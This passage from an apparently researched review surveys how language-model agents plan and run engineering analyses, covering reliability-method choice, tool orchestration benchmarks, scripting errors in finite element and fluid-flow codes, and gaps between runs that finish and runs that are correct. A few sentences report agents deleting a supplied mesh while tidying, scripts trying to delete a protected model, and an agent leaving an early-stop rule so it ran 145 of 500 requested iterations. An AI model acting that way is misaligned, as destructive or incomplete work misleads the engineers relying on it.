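The system therefore understated the failure probability about 19-fold. About 23 of every 1,000 such girders should be expected to fail, but the FORM result predicts about one. If the owner required a β of at least 2.5, the girder would fail the requirement, but the FORM result would show it passing.

FORM's β was 52% too high, more than ten times the 5% that the rule allows, so the correct category was Monte Carlo. The wrong choice also saved little computing time, because the reference calculation needed only 30,000 draws from a formula, which a computer can do very quickly.

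An invented example shows how FORM can miss most of the failure probability. Suppose a structure has two independent standard normal variables and fails whenever the point they define is at least 3 from the origin. The limit state is a circle of radius 3. FORM replaces the circle with a straight line at distance 3 and counts only the failures beyond that line, which gives Φ(−3), or about 1 in 740. The true probability is e^(−9/2), or about 1 in 90, because the structure can fail in every direction.

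The error can also be an overestimate. With the untuned planner, the system used a FORM-based method for a slope stability problem and got a failure probability about four times too high. An engineer therefore can't correct a doubtful FORM result by assuming that the true probability is always higher.

A wrong category does not always give a wrong answer. The rule assigns an advanced method to the six problems with a β above 3.5, but in the full runs the planner sent four of them to FORM. For three of the four, the failure probability was still within 10% of the reference. For the fourth, an offshore platform, it was about one-eighth of the reference. The share of correct categories is a rough guide to the share of usable results, because a harmless departure from the rule and a 19-fold error each count as one mistake.

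Comparing the system's results with direct answers separates arithmetic errors from planning errors. Without tools, Gemma 4's answers had a median error of 76.6%, and the error exceeded 50% on 12 problems, compared with two for the system. Its estimated probability of one rare failure was too low by a factor of more than 10,000. But on the bridge girder, the direct answer was closer to the truth than the system's FORM result. A tested solver removes the arithmetic errors, but it applies the planner's method even when that method is unsuitable.

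The system has two safeguards against such a choice, but the benchmark doesn't show how well they work. Jeon and colleagues never used the refinement step in these runs and did not test whether users would have rejected FORM for the girder. All 20 limit states were formulas, so Monte Carlo simulation took little compute. The planner's choice would matter much more if each draw required a finite element run.

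### Finding the tools and putting them in order

Many jobs require using several tools in the right order. Li and colleagues study such jobs in machine-health analysis, in which engineers use sensor data to diagnose faults and predict how long a part will last. Their benchmark has 99 scenarios about jet engines, bearings, motors, gearboxes and batteries. In a scenario, the model might have to estimate the remaining life of an engine, identify the type of fault in a bearing, or determine whether early repair costs less than waiting for a failure.

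The agent can call 39 tools through the Model Context Protocol. Each scenario requires three to seven of them, five on average, and includes two to four others that look relevant but are not. The requests avoid the words in the tools' names, so the agent can't find the right tool by matching words. Order matters in many scenarios. For example, to decide when to service a fleet, the agent has to predict each machine's remaining life, rank the machines, apply a threshold and only then calculate costs.

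Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, did best. It solved 80 of the 99 scenarios (80.8%) when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each task had its own success criterion, such as a limit on the error in a predicted life or a match with the correct fault.

People scored these runs by hand, while a program scored the tests of six open-weight models. Those tests covered only 25 scenarios, and success rates ranged from 9% to 80%. Li and colleagues used the same criteria for both, but manual scoring is harder for others to repeat, and scorers who know which model they are marking may be lenient on borderline cases. Llama 4 Maverick had the top open-weight score of 80%, but it was tested on only a quarter of the scenarios, so its score doesn't show that it was as good as Opus 4.6.

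Li and colleagues sort failures into three classes:

- Reasoning errors include incoherent plans, misunderstood tasks and calls to unsuitable tools.
- Tool-invocation errors are malformed calls, such as an argument of the wrong type.
- Orchestration errors are valid calls in the wrong order, calls made before the data they need exist, and runs that stop too early.

Most reasoning errors and most orchestration errors would count as planning errors here. The paper says orchestration errors dominate, but it gives no count for each class.

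The most specific figure for sequencing errors is 23% of runs on the 25-scenario subset. A typical error was asking for a prediction before training the model that makes it. An earlier version of the paper, with 75 scenarios and older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.0, also gives 23%, but as a share of failed scenarios. About half of the runs on the subset failed, so 23% of all runs could be nearly half of the failures, whereas 23% of the failures would be only about one run in nine.

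The earlier version also reports that 31% of failed scenarios had an incomplete workflow and 18% involved an unsuitable tool. These are planning errors too, so the older models had trouble with planning whichever reading of the 23% is right.

Agents completed 74.6% of scenarios when the request included the data, but only 53.3% when they had to find it themselves. Some chose the wrong dataset, which is a planning error, and others failed to navigate the file paths, which is closer to a tool-use error. The current paper attributes these rates to Opus 4.6, but they probably describe older models, because both rates appear in the earlier version and both are lower than Opus 4.6's overall score of 80.8%.

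Much of the success comes from the domain tools. Without them, the success rate fell to 25%. Li and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 on 24 battery scenarios, either with the tools or with only retrieved text, such as sensor reports and maintenance manuals. When the request used informal names like "Battery 5", the model solved 19 scenarios in all three runs with the tools and 9 with only text. With exact identifiers, the counts rose to 22 and 16.

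Some of these tools have part of the planning built in. One of them calculates a battery's condition, looks for anomalies, predicts the battery's remaining life and combines the results in a report. An agent that calls it can't get those steps in the wrong order, because the tool's code sets the order. The 80.8% therefore depends on both the model and the design of its tools, and the same model might plan less well with a general finite element package.

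### Whether models call tools better than they plan

Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models are better at calling tools than at planning when to call them. Their main evidence is that malformed calls were common only in the smaller open-weight models, while sequencing errors occurred across models. Their conclusion is plausible, but the benchmark makes calling tools look easier than it is in most engineering work.

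In this benchmark, a tool-invocation error is a call that the tool can't accept. Entering the bracket load as 40 kN instead of 50 kN would not count, because 40 kN is a valid number. The calls are also simpler than those in a stress analysis, so there are fewer ways to get them wrong. Many of the battery tools need only the name of a battery and a cycle number, while a finite element model needs loads, supports, materials and a mesh.

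Li and colleagues revised or removed any scenario that turned out to be unsolvable with the available tools. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a model would recognise that none of its tools suits the job, which is one of the most important planning decisions an engineer makes.

Differences in how failures are classified may explain why *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026) seems to show the opposite result. This benchmark tests agents on business workflows such as cancellations and refunds, and attributes 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's to tool usage. That category includes failed preconditions, where an agent calls a tool before the conditions for using it are met. An engineering equivalent would be running the structural reliability code before obtaining a fatigue life, which Li and colleagues would probably call an orchestration error.

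So the two results do not really contradict each other, and neither is conclusive. A share of failures also does not measure how often a model fails. If a model failed only once, because of a bad plan, planning would account for 100% of its failures.

### Results on newer models

Engineering results from late 2026 look better for planning, although they test only parts of it. In November, Han and colleagues gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, the same task three times each. They had to adjust four parameters of a simulated sand sample until its stiffness, strength and expansion matched a laboratory test. The models succeeded in 20 of 21 sessions, and most of the recorded mistakes were in tool calls and set-up.

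The task description already specified the type of test, the steps and the parameters, so the models did not have to choose a method. They did have to decide which parameters to change and by how much. Of 62 such changes, 43 altered several parameters at once, and the sessions reached similar final values through quite different sequences of changes. Each simulation also showed how far the results were from each target. An engineer who asks for an unknown failure probability can't give the model that feedback.

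*OSWorld-Science* (September 2026) comes closer to testing method. It has agents operate scientific software, including the fluid-flow package Fluent, and assigns each failed Fluent run a single cause. Nine runs failed because of method errors and two because of failed self-checks. Two GPT-5.6 variants, Luna and Terra, accounted for 10 of these 11 failures. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed only four runs between them, each time by running out of steps while setting up the problem. They kept re-entering settings they had already applied.

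This suggests that stronger models make fewer method errors, but the numbers are small and the category is broad. One of the nine method errors was a model's deletion of the supplied mesh while tidying a folder. The repeated settings occurred in at least some runs because the agent could see only its last five steps. A harness with a better record of past actions might have prevented them.

*MechFoundry* (November 2026) leaves more of the planning to the model. Its agents look at a real object and decide what engineering analysis to perform. Two panels of language models then graded the geometry, the supports and loads, and the materials. Both panels gave the supports and loads a low grade in three sessions of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, but in no sessions of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. These grades are weak evidence, because the panels agreed in only 47% to 59% of sessions, and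 the panel from the same model family as the agents tended to be more generous.

Outside engineering, the results for planning are worse. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the documents that a military staff would receive at the start of an operation and asked them to define the problem. The best model met 62% of the 1,257 requirements that experts had written for ten scenarios. Models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer.

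About 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. An engineering plan can also fail by omission. If a model checks the bracket for a single load and never mentions fatigue, a reviewer will find no wrong sentence in its report. The comparison is limited, though, because a military brief covers far more points than a stress analysis, the models had to stay under 3,000 words, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not measure how human planners would score.

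*RoboQuest* (2026) shows why it helps to test planning and execution separately. In it, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol controlled robots that had to search for objects and inspect them. The models carried out the physical skills reliably when they were given the hidden information, but failed most of the full tasks. They often failed because they hadn't collected the evidence they needed, for example by not opening a hiding place. This fits the view that deciding what to do is harder than doing it, at least for robots.

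*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a different problem in puzzle games where one model plans and another acts. A mismatch between the two models occurred in 85.0% of failures, while weak planning or execution itself caused only 8.4%. Engineering systems that divide work among several agents could have the same problem. For example, a planner might ask for "the stress range" and the next agent might supply the peak stress, even though each did its own part correctly.

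### A test that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to give one frontier model the same engineering tasks under three conditions. In the first, it would receive only the user's request. In the second, it would also receive a correct plan that lists the analyses in order. In the third, it would receive the request and a checked list of loads, units, material properties and supports, but would have to plan for itself.

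For a bracket in seawater, the plan would specify a finite element run, then a fatigue calculation with the curve for free corrosion, then the first-order reliability method (FORM). The checked list of inputs would include the 50 kN load but not the calculations to run. If the plan raised the acceptance rate more than the list did, the main weakness would be in planning, and if the list raised it more, the main weakness would be in the inputs.

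The score should depend on the final answer, because the structural reliability problems showed that an unexpected method can still give a good result. The tasks should include some on which FORM fails badly and some that the available tools can't solve. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one would take about 200 tasks per condition if each condition used different tasks, and usually fewer if every condition used the same ones.

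None of these studies has done this for a toolchain of finite element, fatigue and structural reliability programs. The result would also help engineers decide what to review first. If a correct plan made a large difference, an engineer with only a few minutes for review should probably check the plan before the numbers.

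## Errors in setting up and calling the tools

After correctly planning the bracket analysis, the language model has to write a script or input file for each program, and it can get the commands, shape, supports, loads or units wrong. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count these mistakes, but they use different categories, and some count only the mistakes that stopped a run, so their percentages can't be added or ranked.

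### Missing commands, invented commands and missing files

Zhang, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *VFEAgent*, had four general-purpose models write Abaqus scripts for structural problems. They published the results in May and put the failures into three classes:

- In 45% of failures, the script defined the whole model but left out the command that submits the job to the solver or the one that waits for it to finish. The script ended without producing any results.
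- In 30%, the script called a command that does not exist. One example is `mesh.EdgeArray`, which looks for edges in the wrong part of the Abaqus command structure.
- In 25%, the script tried to delete the default model to get a clean start. Abaqus protects that model, so the program crashed.

These shares are a rough guide at best. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many failures they sorted, and the 45% fits poorly with their finding that three of the four models got full marks for handling the job correctly. The scores for safe commands are all multiples of a quarter, so each model may have written as few as four scripts. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the failures using error logs, so they would have missed a script that had a wrong load but ran to the end.

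In *SwarmFoam*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted errors in using OpenFOAM, an open-source fluid-flow package. OpenFOAM reads each problem from a folder of text files, so the language model has to write several files that agree with each other. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, their system completed 21 of 25 cases. After each failed run, it looked for the first error message, rewrote the file responsible and tried again, up to 20 times.

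Configuration errors, meaning errors in the settings for the solver, the fluid and the boundary conditions, made up 71.1% of the errors along the way when the request included a picture and 44.9% when it was text only. In a combustion case, for example, the pressure equation settings lacked the required entry `rhoFinal`. The other classes were bad geometry, missing files, bad syntax and errors that the system couldn't diagnose. A file could be missing because the planning agent had left it out, or because stray text in the model's output made OpenFOAM treat the file as empty.

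Yang and colleagues counted errors rather than cases, so one case that kept failing could add many errors to the total. Their system took every error from a log, and a case passed if it ran to completion. As with VFEAgent, the counts therefore include only errors that the software reported.

### Whether the choice of software matters

In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (April 2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues tested language models on the same 20 problems in three programs. OpenSees is open source, while SAP2000 and ETABS are commercial packages that many structural engineers use. The problems were flat building frames made of columns and beams. Each model attempted every problem ten times per program, and an attempt counted as correct only if the diagrams of internal forces matched the reference.

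| Software | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | System by Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSees | 18% | 79% | 98% |
| SAP2000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ETABS | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The zeros come mostly from errors in how the models wrote the input, not from errors in mechanics. SAP2000 imports a text file and accepts only exact names for its tables and columns. GPT-5.2 wrote the heading "LOAD PATTERNS" instead of "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". Gemini 3 Pro got the headings right but used `GlobalX` for a column called `XorR`. ETABS organises a building by storeys, but both models listed every point and member by its coordinates, as they would for OpenSees.

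Geng and colleagues avoided these errors by splitting the work. One group of agents writes a file that lists the frame's points, members, supports and loads in a format that does not depend on any analysis program. Other agents translate this file for each program, with that program's syntax rules in their prompts. The system uses two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, and costs less per problem than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

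The choice of software matters a great deal when a model writes the format from memory, but very little when the prompt explains the format. However, the comparison put the two general-purpose models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt per script and no syntax rules or error messages to learn from. Most agents in use today would have at least the error messages. In addition, the specialised system handles only rectangular frames.

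In the OpenSees results, every Gemini 3 Pro script that ran gave the correct forces, so its only failures were scripts that did not run. GPT-5.2's scripts ran 51% of the time but were correct only 18% of the time, so about two in three completed runs were wrong. In one case, for a frame with three bays of three, two and four storeys, GPT-5.2 drew a beam from the leftmost column to the rightmost one, across the shorter middle bay.

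### Wrong supports and loads

Zhang and colleagues scored the supports and the loads in each script separately, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Supports | Loads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-Max | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Grok-4 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.30 |

All four models did better on supports than on loads, perhaps because a load needs a size as well as a place and a direction. The paper doesn't define the scores precisely, and they rest on few scripts. Gemini 3 Pro scored low here, but in the building frame problems, none of its completed runs had a wrong load or support that changed the forces. A fixed template spelled out every load in those problems, which probably made them easier.

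In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write scripts for eight beam problems, with 500 runs for each position of the load. At least 99% of the runs were correct. When the model made an error, it usually either added a roller support at the free end of an overhanging beam or extended a load that should have covered the beam from 1 to 2 metres so that it started at 0.

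The second mistake doubles the load, but the first, which adds a support, can be worse. The overhanging beam is 10 m long, with a pinned support at the left end and a roller in the middle. If a 10 kN load hangs from the free end, the roller should push up with 20 kN, the pin should hold the beam down with 10 kN, and the beam should bend most at the roller. With an extra support directly under the load, that support carries all 10 kN and the beam does not bend at all. A fatigue code would then predict that the beam lasts forever. A check of the force balance would miss the error, because the reactions still add up to the load.

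Liang, Talebi Kalaleh and Mei (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis*, found a less obvious mistake in how models applied loads. In their set-up, the sign of a distributed load depends on the order in which the script lists the two ends of a beam. Reversing the order without changing the sign makes the weight on the beam push it upwards. On a frame with two overhanging beams, GPT-4o got the direction right in seven of ten runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in none. When Liang and colleagues added a rule about the sign to the prompt, GPT-4o was right all ten times, so its earlier errors were about the program's sign convention rather than the direction in which the load should act.

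### How MecEng separates coding errors from mechanics errors

The largest of these studies compares each language model's work with an expert's, so it also counts silent errors. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, August 2026) introduced MecEng, a benchmark of 84 tasks about multibody models, which describe how connected bodies move. The first level has 30 tasks with point masses, single bodies and springs. The second has 20 with joints, contact and simple vehicles or robots. The third has 34 with flexible parts that need a finite element mesh.

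Each test on the first two levels goes through the following steps:

1. A program fills in a text description with random values for masses, lengths, stiffnesses and so on.
2. The language model chooses the components it needs from a list, such as a type of joint, and receives the documentation for them.
3. It writes a Python script for Exudyn, an open-source simulation code.
4. The program runs this script and an expert's script with the same values and solver settings.
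5. It compares the two models' connections, their parameter values and the resulting motion.

A script that does not finish usually has a coding error, such as an invented function argument. If it finishes but differs from the expert's, the mistake is usually in the mechanics. Some mechanics mistakes also stop the solver, such as specifying a set of joints that can't physically fit together.

Gerstmayr and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on each of 32 open-weight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced those last two models. The table shows the percentage of tests with each outcome, calculated from the published success rates.

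| Models | Did not finish | Finished, wrong motion | Right motion, failed another check | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 open-weight models, average | 31.7 | 24.2 | 7.0 | 37.1 |
| Best eight open-weight models, average | 9.9 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 91.4 |

The fourth column is hard to interpret because it could include tests where the language model left out a component in step 2, set a wrong value that made no difference to this motion, or built an equivalent model in a different form. The rate of silent errors for Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore probably between 3.6% and 8.3%. Even the lower figure is 12 times its rate of unfinished runs.

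The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6 27B, passed 82.1% of the tests. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B reached 86.0%, the same as GPT-5.2.

For five open-weight models, Gerstmayr and colleagues also counted which values were wrong. The figures are averages per 1,000 tests.

| Wrong values | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment points and other kinematics | 42 | 13 |
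| Mass and inertia | 41 | 10 |
| Joints, springs and dampers | 40 | 28 |
| Initial velocities | 30 | 24 |
| Position and orientation of bodies | 23 | 5 |
| Gravity and loads | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 38 | 42 |

Load errors are the rarest here, although loads were the weakest point in the Abaqus scripts. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Many MecEng models have only gravity or a single force, while every model needs masses and most need connections at exact positions. These counts are therefore not evidence that an engineer can safely skip loads in a review.

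Gerstmayr and colleagues checked the tasks that the best proprietary model had failed and found human errors in the task descriptions and expert reference scripts. There were roughly as many of these errors as the model makes on the first two levels. The researchers corrected them before the final evaluation.

### Geometry, mesh and units

On the third level of MecEng, the language model has to build a 3D part from a written description, mesh it and mark the surfaces where other parts attach. Among other requirements, the part must have exactly the right material, a mass within 1% of the reference and natural frequencies within 5%.

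Claude Opus 4.8 built 82.7% of 440 parts correctly, GPT-5.2 built 80.2%, and six open-weight models averaged 50.7%. Opus 4.8 chose the right components for every part, and almost all its failures showed up at or before the step where the program compared the shapes. The models had particular trouble with bevelled edges. Two of the hardest parts, a mounting bracket and a bearing block with a pedestal, need bevels on only certain edges, and the models often picked the wrong ones. Opus 4.8 never built the bearing block correctly.

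Assembling finished parts caused fewer errors, but some were basic. In one task, the model must place a flexible table on the ground. The table's origin is at the centre of its top, so the model has to raise it by the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models used the height of the legs alone, which leaves the feet slightly below the ground.

Opus 4.8 got 65.4% of its 240 assemblies correct. Most of the failures occurred because a single wrong part made the whole assembly incorrect. When it had all the parts, it succeeded about 92% of the time. A toolchain has the same weakness. If three steps each have an independent 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is only 73%.

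Some geometry errors matter more for fatigue than they do under these criteria. Gerstmayr and colleagues set the mass tolerance at 1% so that small deviations, such as a wrong fillet radius, would not fail that check. The shape and frequency comparisons might still catch a wrong radius, but a small fillet has little effect on either. The stress at a fillet depends strongly on its radius, and fatigue cracks often start there.

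MecEng measures only some mesh errors. If a model asks for a mesh that is too fine, the benchmark corrects it without a penalty, because the mesh is impractical but not wrong. Yang and colleagues found that in OpenFOAM, geometry errors' share of errors was 5.1 percentage points higher when the request included a picture. OpenFOAM's basic mesh tool needs the coordinates of every corner, and language models struggled to produce them for complicated shapes, though a failed mesh check at least makes such errors easy to notice.

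None of these studies counts unit errors separately, and their tasks offer few chances to make them. The frame problems by Liang and colleagues, for example, give everything in newtons, metres and pascals. A real request is more likely to mix kilonewtons with millimetres. One of MarkovSim's two failed runs came from a unit mismatch between steps. OpenFOAM can catch some unit errors, such as a pressure entered as a velocity, because its files state the dimensions of each quantity. Many finite element codes take numbers without units, so the user has to keep the units consistent.

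### Which errors shrink as models improve

MecEng gives the best evidence on this question because it tested all the models on the same tasks. The share of runs that did not finish was 9.9% for the best eight open-weight models and 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The share of scripts with wrong or missing bodies, joints or connections was 11.4% for the open-weight models and 0.8% for Opus 4.8. The gap was smaller for scripts with the right connections but at least one wrong value, which made up 12.6% for the open-weight models and 6.0% for Opus 4.8.

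As a result, the stronger models mostly fail silently. About half of the failed tests across all 32 open-weight models had run to the end, compared with 97% of those for Opus 4.8.

Part of this difference may come from reasoning, since the open-weight models mostly ran without it and the proprietary ones used their default settings. Reasoning cut errors in attachment points, positions and masses to between a third and a fifth of their previous level, but it cut errors in joints and springs by less than a third. It lowered the total score of two Qwen models by about four percentage points.

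In an early study from 2025, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 frame problems, along with one worked example and some rules about layout and loads. It solved every problem at least once in three attempts. In a separate test with five runs per problem, it solved only nine of them every time. Its typical errors were a frame with too few bays, a missing point or a load on the wrong part of the frame. The other models tested solved fewer of the problems within three attempts, with GPT-4 at 85%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 80% and Llama 3.3 at 30%.

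GPT-4o's 100% and GPT-5.2's 18% don't show that models have become worse at frames, because the frames were different, GPT-5.2 had no worked example, and its score is an average over all attempts. When Liu and colleagues removed the worked example from Llama 3.3's prompt, success on three further beam problems fell from nearly 100% to zero, because the scripts had sections missing or out of order.

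Results on an earlier, easier set of multibody tasks from the Innsbruck group behind MecEng are a fairer sign of progress. The best models eventually solved nearly 100% of those tasks, which is one reason Gerstmayr and colleagues more than doubled the number of tasks and made them harder.

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests the more basic skill of writing pieces of a finite element program instead of calling an existing one. The benchmark, first published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, has 33 tasks at the level of a first graduate course. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the ten models tested, solving 30 tasks at least once in five attempts and 26 in all five.

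No model solved the other three tasks. One is to produce the matrix that describes how the forces already in a beam change its stiffness, which is needed to calculate when a frame buckles. The other two need that matrix but don't supply it. When Mohammadzadeh and colleagues supplied all the supporting functions, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each solved the buckling task in all five attempts. The models could combine tested functions correctly but could not write the hardest one themselves, which supports the usual practice of having a model call an established solver.

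### What a schema or syntax check stops

A syntax check tests whether a script or file follows the rules of its language. A schema check tests whether the required fields are present, their names are allowed, and their values are the right type. Together with simple rules about commands and files, these checks can catch most of the errors that would cause a visible failure before the solver starts.

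| Mistake | Check that can stop it |
|---|---|
| The script never submits the job | A search for the required command |
| An invented command or table name | A list of allowed names |
| A missing file or setting | A list of required files and fields |
| A load sent as text instead of a number | A schema |
| Too few supports to hold the structure in place | A rule about supports |
| An extra support, or one in the wrong place | None of these |
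| A valid load of the wrong size or in the wrong place | None of these |
| A bevel on the wrong edge, or a wrong fillet radius | None of these |

Before VFEAgent starts Abaqus, it checks that the script contains the commands to submit the job and wait for it to finish, and it rejects any attempt to delete protected data. If the check or the run fails, a language model repairs the script. All the test scripts ran after at most three repairs. A similar check should just as easily stop the schema-invalid calls that Li and colleagues saw mainly in smaller models.

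These checks still miss many errors in the same system. Its first stage reads an engineering drawing and writes the structure into a file with a fixed schema. The files were valid 90% of the time, compared with 42% for Gemini 3 Pro on its own, but the score for finding the supports was only 0.60, compared with 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues also required the supports to stop the structure from drifting or rotating. Such a rule rejects a beam with too few supports, but it accepts the overhanging beam with an extra roller at its free end.

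These checks matter less as models improve, because the strongest models rarely make the mistakes the checks catch. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 86 of its 1,000 tests on the first two levels of MecEng, and a perfect check for scripts that don't run would have caught only three of those failures.

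## Finished runs that give wrong answers

The strongest models rarely write a script that fails to run, so a completed analysis has become weak evidence that the model did the work correctly. The studies that most directly measure how often completed runs are wrong simulate fluid flow, factories or molecules instead of stresses, but those programs accept wrong inputs in much the same way.

### What a normal exit shows

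A linear finite element code solves the equation K u = F, where F lists the forces on the points of the mesh, u lists their displacements, and K describes how stiffly the elements connect them. Many solvers improve u step by step and stop when the residual, r = F − K u, is close to zero. A small residual shows that the displacements fit the equations in the input file, but the file may still describe the wrong part, supports or load.

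If the bracket's load is entered as 40 kN instead of 50 kN, the forces in F and the displacements in u are both a fifth too small, but the residual is as close to zero as with the correct load. Fluid-flow solvers also test convergence against the equations entered, so a run with the wrong inlet speed can converge without a warning.

A solver can end normally before it has done what the user asked. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for 500 iterations of a flow calculation in OpenFOAM, with results saved every 100. The agent took its settings from a tutorial, including a rule that stops the run once the residuals fall below certain limits. The solver stopped after 145 iterations, logged that the solution had converged and exited without an error. One version of the agent noticed the rule but left it in place.

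### How many finished runs have an acceptable result

Much of the evidence comes from FoamBench, a set of 126 OpenFOAM tasks introduced in *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025). The 110 basic tasks are variations on 11 tutorial cases, and experts wrote the 16 advanced ones. A task counts as solved if the simulation runs and its final flow field is close enough to a reference solution. The best early result came from Foam-Agent, a system of several cooperating agents, using the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its simulations finished on 83.6% of the basic tasks, but it solved only 33.6% of them. On the 16 advanced tasks, 10 simulations finished and 4 tasks were solved.

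Xiao, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (January 2026) that their agent, FlamePilot, finished all 16 advanced tasks and solved 7. Foam-Agent finished 10 and solved 4, so FlamePilot had 9 finished runs with wrong results, compared with 6 for Foam-Agent.

Even a solved task may have needed little judgement. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) identifies nine of the advanced tasks as close variants of existing tutorials, although Somasekharan and colleagues describe the advanced tasks as unlike the tutorials. Success on these nine came mainly from finding the right tutorial and making a few correct edits.

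In November 2026, Yin and colleagues applied a broader standard to the same 126 tasks. A result must pass three tests:

1. Execution completion: the preparation steps, the solver and any extra programs all finish.
2. Numerical soundness: the mesh passes its quality checks, the residuals are small enough, and the values are possible. The share of a cell filled with water, for example, must lie between 0 and 1, give or take 0.001.
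3. Quantities of interest: the numbers that the user wanted agree with a reference. The drag on an aerofoil must usually be within 5%, and the average flow speed in a stirred tank within 10%.

A task counts as accepted only if it passes every required criterion in all three tests. Missing evidence counts as a failure.

Yin and colleagues also built a harder set, ExtFoamBench, with 100 tasks in ten families, such as car bodies, pumps and rising bubbles. They compared their own system, EasyFoam, with three earlier systems on both sets. All four used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model.

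| System | Task set | Finished | Accepted | Share of finished runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | FoamBench | 36 of 126 (28.6%) | 6 (4.8%) | 17% |
| Foam-Agent | FoamBench | 75 of 126 (59.5%) | 5 (4.0%) | 7% |
| ChatCFD | FoamBench | 44 of 126 (34.9%) | 21 (16.7%) | 48% |
| EasyFoam | FoamBench | 123 of 126 (97.6%) | 52 (41.3%) | 42% |
| Foam-Agent | ExtFoamBench | 27 of 100 | 0 | 0% |
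| EasyFoam | ExtFoamBench | 72 of 100 | 6 | 8% |

The execution rate is a poor way to rank these systems. Foam-Agent finished many more FoamBench tasks than ChatCFD, but only a quarter as many of its runs were accepted. ChatCFD's finished runs were slightly more likely to be acceptable than EasyFoam's, even though EasyFoam did far better overall.

On ExtFoamBench, most of EasyFoam's rejected runs had produced the requested numbers. Of the 72 finished runs, 62 were numerically sound, and 56 of those failed the third test. In 51 of the 56, the system had extracted every quantity it needed, but at least one was too far from the reference value.

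The comparison between systems is less certain than the gap between execution and acceptance rates. Yin and colleagues designed EasyFoam, the harder tasks and the acceptance criteria, and they had to adapt the other systems to a newer version of OpenFOAM. This may have put the other systems at a disadvantage, but it can't explain why EasyFoam's own acceptance rate is so far below its execution rate.

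### What wider tolerances and written skills change

A low acceptance rate could mean that the tolerances are too tight. To test this, Yin and colleagues rescored the same outputs twice, once with both the numerical tolerances and the tolerances on the requested quantities halved, and once with both doubled. The table gives the number of accepted tasks.

| Tolerances | EasyFoam, FoamBench (126 tasks) | Foam-Agent, FoamBench (126 tasks) | EasyFoam, ExtFoamBench (100 tasks) |
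|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| Original | 52 | 5 | 6 |
| Double the original | 62 | 8 | 9 |

EasyFoam finished 71 FoamBench runs that the original criteria rejected. Doubling the tolerances allowed 10 of them to pass. Of the other 61, 60 still had at least one error above the doubled tolerance, so most of the rejected results were not close to passing, at least by these criteria.

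EasyFoam mainly adds a library of skills, written procedures for tasks such as preparing a mesh or diagnosing a crash. The agent loads the ones it needs. When a check fails, the agent also finds the stage that caused the failure, repairs it and reruns everything that depends on it. Yin and colleagues tested what each part contributes on 63 FoamBench tasks.

| Version | Finished | Accepted | Finished but rejected |
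|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without skills or repair | 49 | 23 | 26 |
| With skills | 51 | 31 | 20 |
| With skills, rerunning the whole case after a failure | 57 | 32 | 25 |
| With skills and targeted repair (full EasyFoam) | 63 | 35 | 28 |

The skills hardly changed how many runs finished, but eight more had an acceptable result. Targeted repair got another 12 runs to finish, but only four more tasks passed. With one run per task, a difference of four could be luck. Still, the pattern suggests that repair can turn a run that visibly fails into one that finishes with a wrong answer.

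The system can also revise its own skills. After three rounds of revision, the number of accepted tasks rose from 18 to 27, out of 57 that it had not used for revision. After a nozzle simulation crashed with negative absolute temperatures, the system added an instruction for the agent to find the first impossible value and check the boundary conditions before changing the solver settings. Another new instruction is to check how often the program recorded a quantity. In a heated fluid layer, heat flow in and out appeared to differ by 1.6% when sampled every 50 seconds, but only 0.6% when sampled every second.

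These gains may not carry over to new kinds of problems, because the 57 tasks came from the same families as the tasks the revisions were based on. More runs finished and more were acceptable, but the number that finished and were rejected stayed at 27, so an engineer would have had as many wrong results to find as before.

### Results that cannot be traced to a run

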